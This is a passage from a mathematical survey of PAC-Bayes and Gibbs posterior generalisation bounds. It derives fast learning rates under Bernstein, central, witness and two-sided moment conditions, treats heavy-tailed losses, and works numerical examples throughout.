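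Petreczky and colleagues also use their excess-risk bound to bound the error in the estimated parameters. If the population risk is strongly convex, the squared distance from the best parameter is at most a constant times the excess risk. The excess-risk bound is of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, so the distance is of order n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) in classical asymptotic theory. They attribute the slower rate to covering many learning algorithms at once. The rate comes directly from the 1/√n in the excess-risk bound, which can improve to 1/n for independent examples under the Bernstein condition.

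## Faster rates from the Bernstein condition

For bounded losses, the margins so far shrink like 1/√n. In the linear bound, this rate comes from the Hoeffding term βC²/(8n), which is based on the worst-case variance for every predictor and keeps the best β at order √n.

To choose well, however, a learner only has to identify the predictors that are worse than the best one, θ*. The difference between the losses of two similar predictors is much less noisy than either loss. Suppose θ and θ* each misclassify about 10% of e-mails but disagree on only 1% of them. On 10,000 e-mails, the empirical risk of each has a standard deviation of 0.003, but the difference between the two empirical risks has a standard deviation of at most 0.001, because the losses are equal on the 99% of e-mails where the predictors agree.

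The excess loss is Δ_θ(Z) = ℓ_θ(Z) − ℓ_θ*(Z). From here on, R(θ) and R_n(θ) denote excess risks, so R(θ) is the mean of Δ_θ and R_n(θ) is its sample average. Both are zero at θ*. R is never negative, but R_n can be. Subtracting the loss of θ* multiplies all the Gibbs weights exp(−βR_n) by the same factor, so the Gibbs posterior Π_n doesn't change.

### The Bernstein condition

The Bernstein condition says that the excess loss becomes less noisy as a predictor approaches the optimum. It holds with constant K if

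E[Δ_θ²] ≤ K R(θ) for every θ in Θ.

The standard deviation of R_n(θ) is then at most √(K R(θ)/n), which is less than half of R(θ) once R(θ) exceeds 4K/n. A predictor whose excess risk is far above K/n will therefore rarely have lower empirical risk than θ*. If the variance stayed constant near the optimum, we could say this only of predictors with excess risk well above 1/√n.

The simplest case is classification without noise. If θ* never errs, the excess loss of θ is its 0-1 loss, which equals its own square, so K = 1. For any loss ℓ in [0,C], if θ* always has zero loss, the inequality ℓ² ≤ Cℓ gives K = C.

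The Bernstein condition can also hold with noisy labels. Under the margin assumption that Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced in 1999, the probability that Y = 1 given X differs from 1/2 by at least τ for almost every input. Assume also that Θ contains the best possible classifier. Where θ disagrees with it, the squared excess loss is 1 and the mean excess loss, given the input, is at least 2τ. Averaging over inputs gives R(θ) ≥ 2τ E[Δ_θ²], so K = 1/(2τ). If noise flips 10% of the labels, then τ = 0.4 and K = 1.25. K rises to 10 if noise flips 45% of them.

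For squared loss, suppose all prediction errors are at most B in absolute value and the prediction functions form a convex set. Let D be the mean squared difference between the predictions of θ and θ*. Then |Δ_θ| is at most 2B times the absolute difference between the predictions, so E[Δ_θ²] ≤ 4B²D. Mixing the predictors of θ and θ*, with weight t on θ, gives a predictor with excess risk tR(θ) − t(1 − t)D. This cannot be negative, so R(θ) ≥ (1 − t)D. Alquier presents a proof by Peter Bartlett and colleagues that uses t = 1/2 and gives K = 8B². Letting t tend to zero improves this to K = 4B².

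The condition fails, or holds only with a huge K, when two very different predictors are almost equally good. If two classifiers disagree on every input and their risks are 0.499 and 0.501, the worse one has E[Δ_θ²] = 1 and R(θ) = 0.002, so K is at least 500.

### A bound of order 1/n

Alquier proves that a Gibbs posterior with β = n/max(2K, C) satisfies

E∫R dΠ_n ≤ 2 inf over ρ of { ∫R dρ + max(2K, C) KL(ρ‖φ)/n }.

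The proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the excess loss, where earlier proofs applied Hoeffding's inequality to the loss. Let g(x) = (eˣ − 1 − x)/x², which increases with x. Since −Δ_θ is at most C, we have for every ω > 0

exp(−ωΔ_θ) ≤ 1 − ωΔ_θ + ω²g(ωC)Δ_θ².

We take expectations, use 1 + x ≤ eˣ and insert the Bernstein condition:

E exp(−ωΔ_θ) ≤ exp(−ωR(θ)[1 − Kωg(ωC)]).

Now set ω = 1/max(2K, C). Then Kω ≤ 1/2 and g(ωC) ≤ g(1) ≈ 0.72, so the square bracket is at least 1/2. The examples are independent, so with β = ωn,

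E exp(β[R(θ)/2 − R_n(θ)]) ≤ 1.

Bernstein's inequality replaces the Hoeffding term with a variance term that is at most half of the excess risk and can therefore be absorbed into it.

The remaining steps are the same as before. Averaging over the prior, changing the measure and applying Jensen's inequality gives

½ E∫R dΠ_n ≤ E[ ∫R_n dΠ_n + KL(Π_n‖φ)/β ].

The Gibbs posterior minimises the expression in square brackets on every sample. Exchanging the expectation and the infimum then replaces R_n with R, which proves the theorem. The infimum equals −(1/β) log Z(β), where the population integral Z now contains the excess risk.

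In the running example, with 1,000 predictors, n = 10,000 and K = C = 1, we take ρ to be the point mass on θ*. The expected excess risk is then at most 4 log(1,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.0028, compared with 0.0186 from the slow-rate bound. With a million observations, the two bounds are 0.000028 and 0.0019.

The advantage depends on K. The next table uses the 0-1 loss and constant label noise, again with n = 10,000.

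| Labels flipped | K | Bound on expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.0028 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 0.0035 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 0.0069 |
| 45% | 10 | 0.0276 |

Once K exceeds about 6.7, the slow bound is the smaller of the two at this sample size.

The factor of 2 in the theorem multiplies only the excess risk. If it multiplied the total risk and the best predictor had a 10% error rate, the bound would not fall below 20%, however large the sample.

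For a finite Θ, a high-probability bound takes little extra work. Since R_n(θ*) = 0 on every sample, we can compare with θ* without a reverse inequality. Markov's inequality adds log(1/δ) to log M, and with probability at least 0.95 the average excess risk is at most 0.0040, compared with the best high-probability margin of 0.0345 in the previous section.

Because β is now proportional to n, the learning rate ω stays constant as data arrive, as the coherence argument of Bissiri and colleagues requires. But the learner has to know K or an upper bound on it. The proof still works with a smaller β, and the complexity term becomes 2KL(ρ‖φ)/β, so halving β at most doubles the bound. If β is too large, the square bracket may be negative, and then the proof gives no bound.

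With continuous parameters, the comparison distribution has to spread around θ*. Let the prior be uniform on a ball of radius B in d dimensions, let the loss change by at most L times the distance between parameters, and write m = max(2K, C). A uniform distribution on a small ball of radius s around θ* has average excess risk at most Ls and divergence d log(B/s). If the best radius, s = md/(Ln), is small enough for this ball to fit inside the prior's, the bound is

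(2md/n) log(eBLn/(md)).

This rate is of order (d log n)/n, whereas the slow rate in d dimensions is √(d log n/n). A prior centred on parameters with low population risk can remove the log n factor.

### Rates between 1/√n and 1/n

Many problems satisfy only a weaker condition, with an exponent κ ≥ 1:

E[Δ_θ²] ≤ K R(θ)^(1/κ).

For an example with κ = 2, let X be uniform on [−1, 1], let Y = 1 with probability (1 + X)/2, and let the predictors be thresholds that predict 1 when X ≥ t. The best threshold is zero. Threshold t disagrees with it on a fraction |t|/2 of inputs, but mostly where the label is nearly random, so its excess risk is only t²/4. Therefore E[Δ_θ²] = |t|/2 = √R(θ).

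We can guess the rate by asking when the excess risk equals the standard deviation of its estimate. Solving R = √(R^(1/κ)/n) gives

R = n^(−κ/(2κ−1)).

Catoni's 2007 monograph proves oracle bounds with this rate for classification. Alquier notes that the rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a faster rate over all problems that satisfy the condition. The rate is 1/n for κ = 1 and n^(−2/3) for κ = 2, and it approaches 1/√n as κ grows. With n = 10,000 and all constants set to 1, these three values are 0.0001, 0.0022 and 0.01.

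For κ > 1, the learning rate must again shrink as the sample size grows. In *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, Grünwald and Mehta (2020) obtain these rates, up to logarithmic factors, with ω of order n^(−(κ−1)/(2κ−1)), which is n^(−1/3) in the threshold example.

### One-sided conditions and posterior mass

The proof of the 1/n bound used the Bernstein condition and the bounded loss only to show that E exp(−ωΔ_θ) ≤ exp(−ωR(θ)/2). Syring and Martin (2022), in *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses*, assume an inequality of this kind directly. If we measure distance from θ* by excess risk, they require constants c > 0 and ω̄ > 0 such that

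E exp(−ωΔ_θ) ≤ exp(−cωR(θ)) for all ω between 0 and ω̄.

By Jensen's inequality, c cannot exceed 1. The loss need not be bounded. For instance, if Δ_θ is Gaussian with variance at most K R(θ), the left-hand side is at most exp(−ωR(θ)[1 − ωK/2]), so any ω below 2/K works. Syring and Martin need the inequality only for θ at some distance from θ*.

They use it to bound the posterior probability of bad predictors. For a threshold x, this probability is a ratio:

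Π_n(R > x) = N/D, with N = ∫ over {R > x} of exp(−ωnR_n) dφ and D = ∫exp(−ωnR_n) dφ.

The numerator is easy. By independence, the expectation of exp(−ωnR_n(θ)) is at most exp(−cωnR(θ)), and so E N ≤ exp(−cωnx).

The denominator is harder, because we need a lower bound. The condition limits the chance that a bad predictor looks good on the sample. But D is small when good predictors look bad, and a one-sided condition does not exclude that. Syring and Martin therefore make a separate assumption about the prior. Let G be the set of predictors with R(θ) ≤ ε and Var(Δ_θ) ≤ ε, and let φ_G be the prior restricted to G and rescaled to total mass 1. Jensen's inequality gives

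D ≥ φ(G) exp(−ωn∫R_n dφ_G).

The integral on the right has mean at most ε and variance at most ε/n. By Chebyshev's inequality it exceeds 2ε with probability at most 1/(nε), and otherwise D ≥ φ(G) exp(−2ωnε). (The version in the paper has an extra factor of 1/2.) The bounds on N and D together give

E Π_n(R > x) ≤ exp(−cωnx + 2ωnε)/φ(G) + 1/(nε).

If φ(G) is at least exp(−bnε) for some constant b, the first term decays exponentially in nε when x is a large enough multiple of ε. The posterior probability of an excess risk above x is then of order 1/(nε) on average.

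The distribution φ_G is a comparison distribution fixed before the data are observed, like the one in the proof of the high-probability bound for bounded losses. That proof used Hoeffding's inequality to bound R_n from above with high probability. Here we control only the variance, so the failure probability falls like 1/(nε) instead of exponentially. A two-sided moment condition gives exponential control in this direction too.

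With finitely many predictors, we can take G = {θ*}. Then D is at least 1/M on every sample, because R_n(θ*) = 0. In the running example with ω = c = 1/2, this gives E Π_n(R > 0.005) ≤ 1,000 exp(−12.5) ≈ 0.004. Applying Markov's inequality to the bound on the average excess risk gives a weaker bound of 0.0028/0.005, or about 0.55.

Syring and Martin make the same comparison with the results of Grünwald and Mehta, who bound the average excess risk. That approach gives a weaker bound on the posterior probability of bad predictors, but its condition on the prior is also weaker. It requires prior mass only on predictors with small excess risk, whatever their variance, because the mean of R_n(θ) is R(θ). Under the Bernstein condition with κ = 1, the difference between the prior conditions hardly matters, since a small excess risk then implies a small variance.

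### A bound without conditions

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-Entropy to KL-Entropy*, proved an inequality that needs no condition on the loss. It replaces the excess risk with

A_ω(θ) = −(1/ω) log E exp(−ωΔ_θ),

which Grünwald and Mehta call the annealed excess risk. For every fixed θ, independence gives E exp(ωn[A_ω(θ) − R_n(θ)]) = 1 by definition. The usual steps then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

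∫A_ω dρ ≤ ∫R_n dρ + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)]/(ωn).

This has the form of a fast bound, but A_ω(θ) is at most R(θ) and may be negative. In the Gaussian example it equals R(θ) − ωσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of Δ_θ. To bound the excess risk R itself, we have to show that A_ω is at least a constant fraction of R, which is Syring and Martin's condition.

Zhang applied the inequality to density estimation with log loss, where the excess risk of a model p_θ is its KL divergence from the true distribution. That divergence can be infinite. For example, if ten flips of a fair coin all land heads, the maximum likelihood estimate gives tails probability zero, so its excess risk is infinite. The Hellinger distance is always finite, and for 0 < ω < 1, A_ω is at least the square of that distance, up to constants. Zhang therefore states the results in Hellinger-type distances, so they hold without a bound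 on the ratio of the densities.

### The central and witness conditions

Grünwald and Mehta split the comparison between A_ω and R into two conditions, one for each tail of the excess loss.

The strong central condition is E exp(−ω̄Δ_θ) ≤ 1 for every θ, or equivalently A_ω̄(θ) ≥ 0. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a predictor's loss on a new example is lower than that of θ* by more than a is then at most exp(−ω̄a). For log loss and a correct model, the condition holds with ω̄ = 1 because exp(−Δ_θ) is the ratio p_θ/p_θ*, whose mean is at most 1.

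The central condition does not control how much worse than θ* a predictor can be. Simplifying an example of theirs, take a predictor that matches θ* except on one example in a million, where its excess loss is a million. Its excess risk is 1 and it satisfies the central condition for every ω̄. Yet on about 99% of samples of size 10,000, it looks exactly as good as θ*. The witness condition excludes such cases. It requires constants u > 0 and c in (0, 1] such that

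E[Δ_θ · 1{Δ_θ ≤ u}] ≥ c R(θ) for every θ,

where the indicator 1{Δ_θ ≤ u} equals 1 if the excess loss is at most u and 0 otherwise. Rare, enormous losses may then account for at most a fraction 1 − c of the excess risk.

Under both conditions, Grünwald and Mehta prove that for every ω < ω̄

R(θ) ≤ (1/c) · (ωu + 1)/(1 − ω/ω̄) · A_ω(θ).

Together with the inequality for A_ω, this gives a fast rate for the excess risk. With ω̄ = u = c = 1 and ω = 1/2, the constant is 3. For bounded excess losses, the witness condition holds with u equal to the bound and c = 1. Tim van Erven and colleagues showed in 2015 that, for these losses, the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with κ = 1.

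For unbounded losses, the witness condition is much weaker than the central condition. Under squared loss, if the set of predictions is convex and bounded by r and the mean of Y² given X is at most v, the Bernstein condition holds with K = 8(√v + r)², and the witness condition holds with u = 2K and c = 1/2. The labels need no finite moment beyond the second. But the central condition fails if Y has polynomial tails, because the excess loss is linear in Y, so its lower tail is also polynomial and E exp(−ωΔ_θ) is infinite.

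Grünwald and Mehta handle such tails by comparing each predictor's loss with an artificial loss instead of the loss of θ*. This artificial loss is the soft minimum −(1/ω) log ∫exp(−ω ℓ_θ) dQ, where the distribution Q on Θ is chosen to minimize its expected value. It satisfies the central condition by construction. Its expected value may be lower than the risk of any predictor in Θ, but the gap closes as ω falls, and how fast it closes determines the rate. The resulting bounds hold only in expectation.

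Syring and Martin instead clip the loss at a level that grows with n. If the loss has s > 1 finite moments, clipping at n^(1/s) with ω of order n^(−1/s) gives an excess risk of order n^(1/s − 1), ignoring logarithms. This rate is 1/√n with two moments and n^(−3/4) with four. For squared loss, four finite moments of the loss require eight finite moments of the prediction error.

### Why a certificate is harder

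The fast bounds do not give the learner a certificate because, even before we replace R_n with R, the right-hand side contains R_n(θ), which includes the sample loss of the unknown θ*. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, point out an exception for empirical risk minimisers. R_n is never positive for a minimiser, so the learner can drop the term. The learner can compute the rest if it knows the constants in the Bernstein condition, as with bounded squared loss.

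But that bounds only the excess risk, and a certificate must bound the total risk, which includes the risk of θ*. Even if Θ contains only one classifier, so that its excess risk is zero, its error rate on the sample varies around its risk. By the central limit theorem, this variation shrinks only at the rate 1/√n.

Grünwald and colleagues show that the divergence can be removed from this slow term. For κ = 1, they bound the gap between total risk and total empirical risk by the sum of the average of R_n, a term of order KL/n, and a term of order 1/√n that does not contain the divergence. This matters when the divergence is large. For the Gaussian with 100 parameters, where KL = 231, √(KL/(2n)) is 0.107 at n = 10,000, whereas KL/n is 0.023.

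Their constants are too large for this to help at such sample sizes. With K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the 1/√n term alone is about 5.2 at n = 10,000, even though the loss never exceeds 1.

*PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (2019) gives a bound that the learner can compute for any posterior. The bound replaces θ* with an estimate from part of the data and uses an empirical second-moment term that becomes small under the Bernstein condition, so the learner doesn't need to know K or κ. In 2021, Grünwald and colleagues left open whether their own bound could also be made fully computable, though they thought it likely.

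## Two-sided moment conditions and unbounded losses

Squared loss with Gaussian noise is unbounded, so bounds for bounded losses do not cover the most common regression model. One-sided exponential conditions cover it, but they limit only how often a bad predictor has a low loss on the sample. A high-probability bound in terms of population risk must also limit how often a good predictor has a high loss on the sample. Wang and Yang obtain both limits from a single assumption.

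### The condition and its two halves

The assumption concerns the centred excess loss Δ_θ − R(θ). It requires constants L > 0 and b > 0 such that, for every θ and every ω between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

E exp(ω[Δ_θ − R(θ)]) ≤ exp(ω²L R(θ)/2).

A Gaussian excess loss with variance L R(θ) satisfies this condition with equality for every ω. In general, both tails of the excess loss must decay at least exponentially, and its spread must shrink as θ approaches the optimum. If several parameters minimise the population risk, the condition must hold for each choice of θ*.

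For ω > 0, the two signs of the exponent give two inequalities:

E exp(−ωΔ_θ) ≤ exp(−(1 − ωL/2) ωR(θ)),

E exp(ωΔ_θ) ≤ exp((1 + ωL/2) ωR(θ)).

The first inequality is useful only if ω < 2/L, because otherwise the factor 1 − ωL/2 is not positive. Syring and Martin had already used it, with the same two limits on ω, to check their one-sided condition. Wang and Yang add the second inequality.

### From the two halves to population risk

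Fix ω below both 2/L and 1/(2b). By independence, the first half gives

E exp(ωn[(1 − ωL/2)R(θ) − R_n(θ)]) ≤ 1

for each θ. We average over the prior, change the measure and apply Markov's inequality with failure probability δ/2. Since Π_n minimises ∫R_n dρ + KL(ρ‖φ)/(ωn), the forward inequality for Π_n implies that, for every ρ,

(1 − ωL/2)∫R dΠ_n ≤ ∫R_n dρ + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(2/δ)]/(ωn).

The same steps applied to the second half give the reverse inequality, again with failure probability δ/2:

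∫R_n dρ ≤ (1 + ωL/2)∫R dρ + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(2/δ)]/(ωn).

By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding them removes R_n:

(1 − ωL/2)∫R dΠ_n ≤ (1 + ωL/2)∫R dρ + 2[KL(ρ‖φ) + log(2/δ)]/(ωn).

It remains to choose ρ. With γ = (1 + ωL/2)ωn/2, the terms that depend on ρ are 2/(ωn) times γ∫R dρ + KL(ρ‖φ). The population Gibbs measure φ_γ minimises this sum, and the minimum is −log Z(γ). Wang and Yang's theorem follows: with probability at least 1 − δ,

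∫R dΠ_n ≤ 2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [−log Z((1 + ωL/2)ωn/2) + log(2/δ)].

The right-hand side does not depend on the sample. Earlier asymptotic theory used uniform laws of large numbers to relate the empirical integral to the population integral, and this left a random remainder of unspecified size. Here the corresponding term is log(2/δ).

Wang and Yang fix ρ before the reverse step, yet they still average over the prior and change the measure, which costs a second divergence. The fixed-comparison argument for bounded losses works here too and removes it. The best comparison is then φ_{2γ}, and the bound becomes

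∫R dΠ_n ≤ 1/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [−log Z((1 + ωL/2)ωn) + 2 log(2/δ)].

The new bound halves the prefactor and doubles the argument of Z. It never exceeds the old bound, because −log Z(2γ) is at most twice −log Z(γ).

### Squared loss with sub-Gaussian noise

Let Y = f*(X) + ε, where the noise has mean zero given X and satisfies E exp(tε) ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every t. Such noise is called sub-Gaussian. Gaussian noise with variance σ² satisfies the inequality with equality, and bounded noise satisfies it for some σ. Assume that the model contains f* and that all predictions lie in [−B, B]. If D = f_θ(X) − f*(X) is the difference between the two predictions, then

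Δ_θ = D² − 2εD and R(θ) = E[D²].

The noise enters only through 2εD, so its effect vanishes as the predictions approach f*.

To verify the condition, Wang and Yang first average over the noise, which contributes a factor of at most exp(2σ²ω²D²). This leaves an exponential moment of D² with exponent t = ω + 2σ²ω². Since D² is at most 4B², its variance is at most 4B²R(θ), and Bernstein's inequality bounds the moment. If |ω| is at most 3/(16B²) and at most 1/(2σ²), then |t| ≤ 2|ω|, and the condition holds with

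L = 32B² + 4σ².

For B = σ = 1, this gives L = 36. The upper limits on ω are 1/(2b) = 3/16 and 2/L = 1/18, so ω must be below 1/18. The prefactor is smallest at ω = 1/L = 1/36, where it equals 4L/n = 144/n and the argument of Z is n/48. With 1,000 regression functions, a uniform prior, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, −log Z is at most log 1,000, so the theorem bounds the average excess risk by 0.153. The fixed comparison lowers this bound to 0.103.

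Ordinary Bayesian inference for Gaussian noise with variance 1 uses ω = 1/2, nine times the upper limit 2/L. This limit is below the Bayesian value 1/(2σ²) for every B and σ. At ω = 1/36, the Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior for an assumed noise variance of 18.

Such a small ω worsens the predictor as well as the bound. An example is linear regression with d uncorrelated inputs of mean zero and variance 1, a flat prior and a large sample, ignoring the limit on the predictions. The least-squares estimate has an excess risk of about d/n, and the spread of the posterior adds d/(2ωn), so the average excess risk is about 2d/n at ω = 1/2 and 19d/n at ω = 1/36.

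Much of the restriction comes from rounding in the lemma. The variance of the excess loss is at most 4(B² + σ²)R(θ), or 8R(θ) in the example, far below 36R(θ). We can do better by calculating the moments directly. Averaging over the noise gives

E exp(−ωΔ_θ) ≤ E exp(−ω(1 − 2σ²ω)D²).

The exponential is convex in D², so between 0 and 4B² it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. For B = σ = 1 and ω = 1/4, this shows that the right-hand side is at most exp(−0.098R(θ)). The same argument bounds E exp(Δ_θ/4) by exp(0.87R(θ)). Using a fixed comparison, we obtain

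∫R dΠ_n ≤ (10.2/n) · [−log Z(0.87n) + 2 log(2/δ)].

The prefactor drops from 72/n to 10.2/n, and the bound for the 1,000 regression functions drops from 0.103 to 0.0145. The learning rate is now half the Bayesian value.

The last factor of two is harder to recover. At ω = 1/2 the exponent ω(1 − 2σ²ω) is zero, and with Gaussian noise E exp(−Δ_θ/2) equals 1 for every predictor, however bad. A proof that covers ordinary Bayes therefore cannot rely on this moment alone and needs some other way to exclude bad predictors.

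### Logistic loss away from the optimum

In classification with labels Y = ±1, a real-valued score f has logistic loss log(1 + exp(−Yf)). If η(X) is the probability that Y = 1 given X, the best score is the log-odds f* = log(η/(1 − η)). Wang and Yang assume that all scores lie in [−B, B] and that η(X) stays between τ and 1 − τ. They verify the two-sided condition with L = 8/(τ(1 − τ)) and b = log(1 + e^B), but only for scores close to f* at every input.

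The theorem needs more than this because its forward step averages an exponential moment over the whole prior. The first half of the condition must therefore hold for almost every θ under the prior, including bad classifiers. Wang and Yang note that restricting the integral Z to a neighbourhood of f* can only increase −log Z. This justifies using a local comparison distribution, but the Gibbs posterior may also put weight outside the neighbourhood, where the local lemma does not control the risk.

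Bounded scores are enough to close this gap. Given X, the expected logistic loss is a convex function of the score f, with second derivative s(f)(1 − s(f)), where s(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). On [−B, B], this derivative is at least κ = e^B/(1 + e^B)². If the model contains f*, then f* lies in the same interval, and the expected excess loss given X is at least κ(f − f*)²/2. The excess loss itself is at most |f − f*| in absolute value. Therefore

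E[Δ_θ²] ≤ (2/κ)R(θ) for every θ,

which is the Bernstein condition on the whole parameter space. Since |Δ_θ| is also at most B, Bernstein's inequality gives the two-sided condition with L = 4/κ for |ω| ≤ 3/(2B).

This constant grows like 4e^B because it uses the smallest curvature anywhere in the interval. A more careful estimate grows only linearly in B. The logarithm of the curvature has a slope between −1 and 1, so at distance h from f* the curvature is at least e^(−h) times its value at f*. Integrating twice shows that the expected excess loss at that distance is at least

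τ(1 − τ)(h − 1 + e^(−h)).

Since h² ≤ (h + 2)(h − 1 + e^(−h)), the two-sided condition holds with L = 2(H + 2)/(τ(1 − τ)), where H is the largest possible distance between a score and f*. H is at most B + log((1 − τ)/τ). For τ = 0.1, this gives H ≤ B + log 9 and L = 200(H + 2)/9.

| Limit B on scores | Local L | Global L from smallest curvature | Global L, linear in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| log 9 ≈ 2.2 | 89 | 44 | 142 |
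| 5 | 89 | 602 | 204 |
| 10 | 89 | 88,100 | 315 |

In the first row, a global constant is smaller than the local one, because the local proof loses a factor of two when it approximates the curvature near f*. If the model allows scores far beyond the true log-odds, the global constant gives a larger prefactor. At B = 5 its best prefactor is 818/n, compared with the 356/n that the local constant would give if it applied everywhere.

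When a moment condition holds on only part of the parameter space, another option is to bound the posterior probability of the remaining parameters separately. Syring and Martin do this for quantile regression, where the variance of the excess loss is bounded by a multiple of its mean near θ* but only by a multiple of the squared mean further away. They prove their exponential inequality on a ball that grows with n, and use the convexity of the loss to show that the posterior probability outside the ball vanishes. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so a global inequality is easier to use for neural networks.

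### What the second half buys

For small ω, expanding both sides of the two-sided condition gives

Var(Δ_θ) ≤ L R(θ).

For bounded losses, the Bernstein condition in turn implies the two-sided condition. If |Δ_θ| ≤ C and E[Δ_θ²] ≤ K R(θ), the exponential estimate behind the 1/n bound holds for both signs of ω and gives the two-sided condition with L = 1.44K for |ω| ≤ 1/C. The two-sided condition is therefore stronger than the Bernstein condition only when the loss is unbounded.

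Even then, a bound in expectation does not use the second half. For a fixed ρ, the mean of ∫R_n dρ is ∫R dρ, so the first half alone gives

E∫R dΠ_n ≤ −log Z(ωn)/((1 − ωL/2)ωn).

Alquier notes that such expectation bounds have high-probability counterparts. For these, we have to control ∫R_n dρ from above at one fixed ρ, and a variance bound is enough. The variance of ∫R_n dρ is at most (L/n)∫R dρ. By Chebyshev's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

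∫R_n dρ ≤ ∫R dρ + √(2L∫R dρ/(nδ)).

The square root is at most (ωL/2)∫R dρ + 1/(ωnδ), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. This gives

∫R_n dρ ≤ (1 + ωL/2)∫R dρ + 1/(ωnδ),

the same reverse inequality as before, with 1/δ in place of log(2/δ). Combined with the forward inequality, it yields

∫R dΠ_n ≤ 1/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [−log Z((1 + ωL/2)ωn) + log(2/δ) + 1/δ].

| Control of R_n from above | What the reverse step adds | At δ = 0.05 | At δ = 0.001 |
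|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bound | 1/δ | 20 | 1,000 |
| Second half of the two-sided condition | log(2/δ) | 3.7 | 7.6 |

How much this matters depends on the size of −log Z. If −log Z = 500, the variance version is 3% larger than the exponential one at δ = 0.05, but almost three times as large at δ = 0.001. The variance version is still much tighter than the bound obtained by applying Markov's inequality to the bound in expectation.

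Wang and Yang point out that Syring and Martin's one-sided condition requires a separate analysis of the empirical risk. For a population-risk bound, the variance bound is enough for this analysis. With finitely many predictors, we can skip it by comparing directly with θ*. For the 1,000 regression functions with L = 36, the direct comparison gives a bound of 0.071, lower than the 0.103 obtained with a reverse step.

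A noiseless regression shows that the second half can fail while the rest of the argument works. Let Y = θ*X, where X has density 3x^(−4) for x ≥ 1, and use the predictors θx with θ in [−1, 1] and the absolute error. The excess loss Δ_θ = |θ − θ*|X is nonnegative and has a polynomial upper tail, so E exp(ωΔ_θ) is infinite for every ω > 0 and every θ ≠ θ*. But E[Δ_θ²] is at most 4R(θ), and e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, so the first half holds with L = 4. The variance bound holds with the same L, so the bound with 1/δ applies.

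### Heavy tails and certificates

Squared loss with heavy-tailed labels is harder, because both exponential moments of the excess loss can be infinite. The total loss is still non-negative, however, and this is enough for a certificate. Write T(θ) for the total population risk and T_n(θ) for its sample average. If E[ℓ_θ²] ≤ M for every θ, the inequality for e^(−x) gives

E exp(ω[T(θ) − ℓ_θ(Z)]) ≤ exp(ω²M/2).

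*PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) derives from this that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

∫T dρ ≤ ∫T_n dρ + [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(1/δ)]/(ωn) + ωM/2.

A few very large losses can inflate T_n but cannot make it too small. In the running example with one selected predictor and M = 1, the best ω gives a margin of 0.0445.

Holland quotes an older bound by Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj that uses the variance instead of an exponential moment. If V is the variance of the loss averaged over the prior, the margin is

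√(V ∫(dρ/dφ)² dφ/(nδ)).

For the same predictor and V = 1, this equals 1.41, because the integral is 1,000, whereas the KL divergence is only log 1,000, and because δ enters as 1/δ. But the bound does not require a non-negative loss, and depends on central moments. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) points out that central moments can be much smaller than raw moments. For example, a loss with mean 100 and variance 1 has a second moment of 10,001.

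Casado, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bounds for unbounded losses*, let each predictor have its own tail. They define

Λ_θ(ω) = log E exp(ω[T(θ) − ℓ_θ(Z)])

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

∫T dρ ≤ ∫T_n dρ + inf over ω of { [KL(ρ‖φ) + log(n/δ)]/(ω(n − 1)) + (1/ω)∫Λ_θ(ω) dρ }.

The infimum is inside the bound, so the optimal ω may depend on the sample. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) had obtained a near-optimal ω by dividing the possible samples into finitely many events and applying a union bound. Casado and colleagues optimise ω exactly, which introduces the additional log n.

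Averaging Λ_θ over the posterior can give a tighter bound than a single constant when predictors differ widely. In one set of experiments with Inception networks on CIFAR-10, the variance of the log loss was 3.58 after standard training, 2.21 with L2 regularisation and 12.6 after training on random labels. A single constant for all networks would have to be large enough for the network trained on random labels. For sub-Gaussian losses, the margin is proportional to the square root of the constant. If the constants were in the same proportion as these variances, a posterior on networks like the regularised one would have a margin 2.4 times smaller than the single constant gives.

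If a known function ψ_θ(ω) bounds Λ_θ(ω), then for fixed ω the best posterior weights each predictor by exp(−(n − 1)[ωT_n(θ) + ψ_θ(ω)]) times the prior. Unlike the ordinary Gibbs posterior, this posterior also penalises predictors with variable losses. Wang and Yang's condition also has a different tail bound for each predictor, ω²L R(θ)/2, but this bound is a multiple of the excess risk, so they can move it to the left-hand side and keep the ordinary Gibbs posterior.

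### Heavy tails and population risk

Casado and colleagues need to bound only T − T_n, for which a finite risk guarantees that Λ_θ exists. They consider T_n − T less important in practice because most state-of-the-art models fit their training data almost perfectly. They state that their method requires sub-exponential losses for two-sided bounds. A population-risk bound does use T_n − T, however, since a few extreme observations can raise T_n even for the best predictor. With only a finite variance, the bound on T_n − T for the ordinary sample average depends on 1/δ, as above.

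Holland instead replaces the sample average with a truncated one:

T_ψ(θ) = (s/n) Σ ψ(ℓ_θ(Z_i)/s).

The function ψ equals u − u³/6 for |u| ≤ √2 and is constant beyond that, at ±2√2/3. Small losses therefore count almost in full, while large ones reach a ceiling. For a single predictor with E[ℓ_θ²] = M, Holland sets s² = nM/(2 log(1/δ)) and shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|T_ψ(θ) − T(θ)| ≤ √(2M log(1/δ)/n).

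With n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, s is 40.9 and the error is at most 0.0245. A loss of 1,000 counts as 38.5, so it adds 0.004 to the average instead of 0.1.

Holland's PAC-Bayes version assumes bounded second and third moments. It leads to a robust Gibbs posterior with weights exp(−√n T_ψ), and has a margin of order 1/√n apart from one term,

∫exp(√n[T − T_ψ]) dφ / ∫exp(T − T_ψ) dφ.

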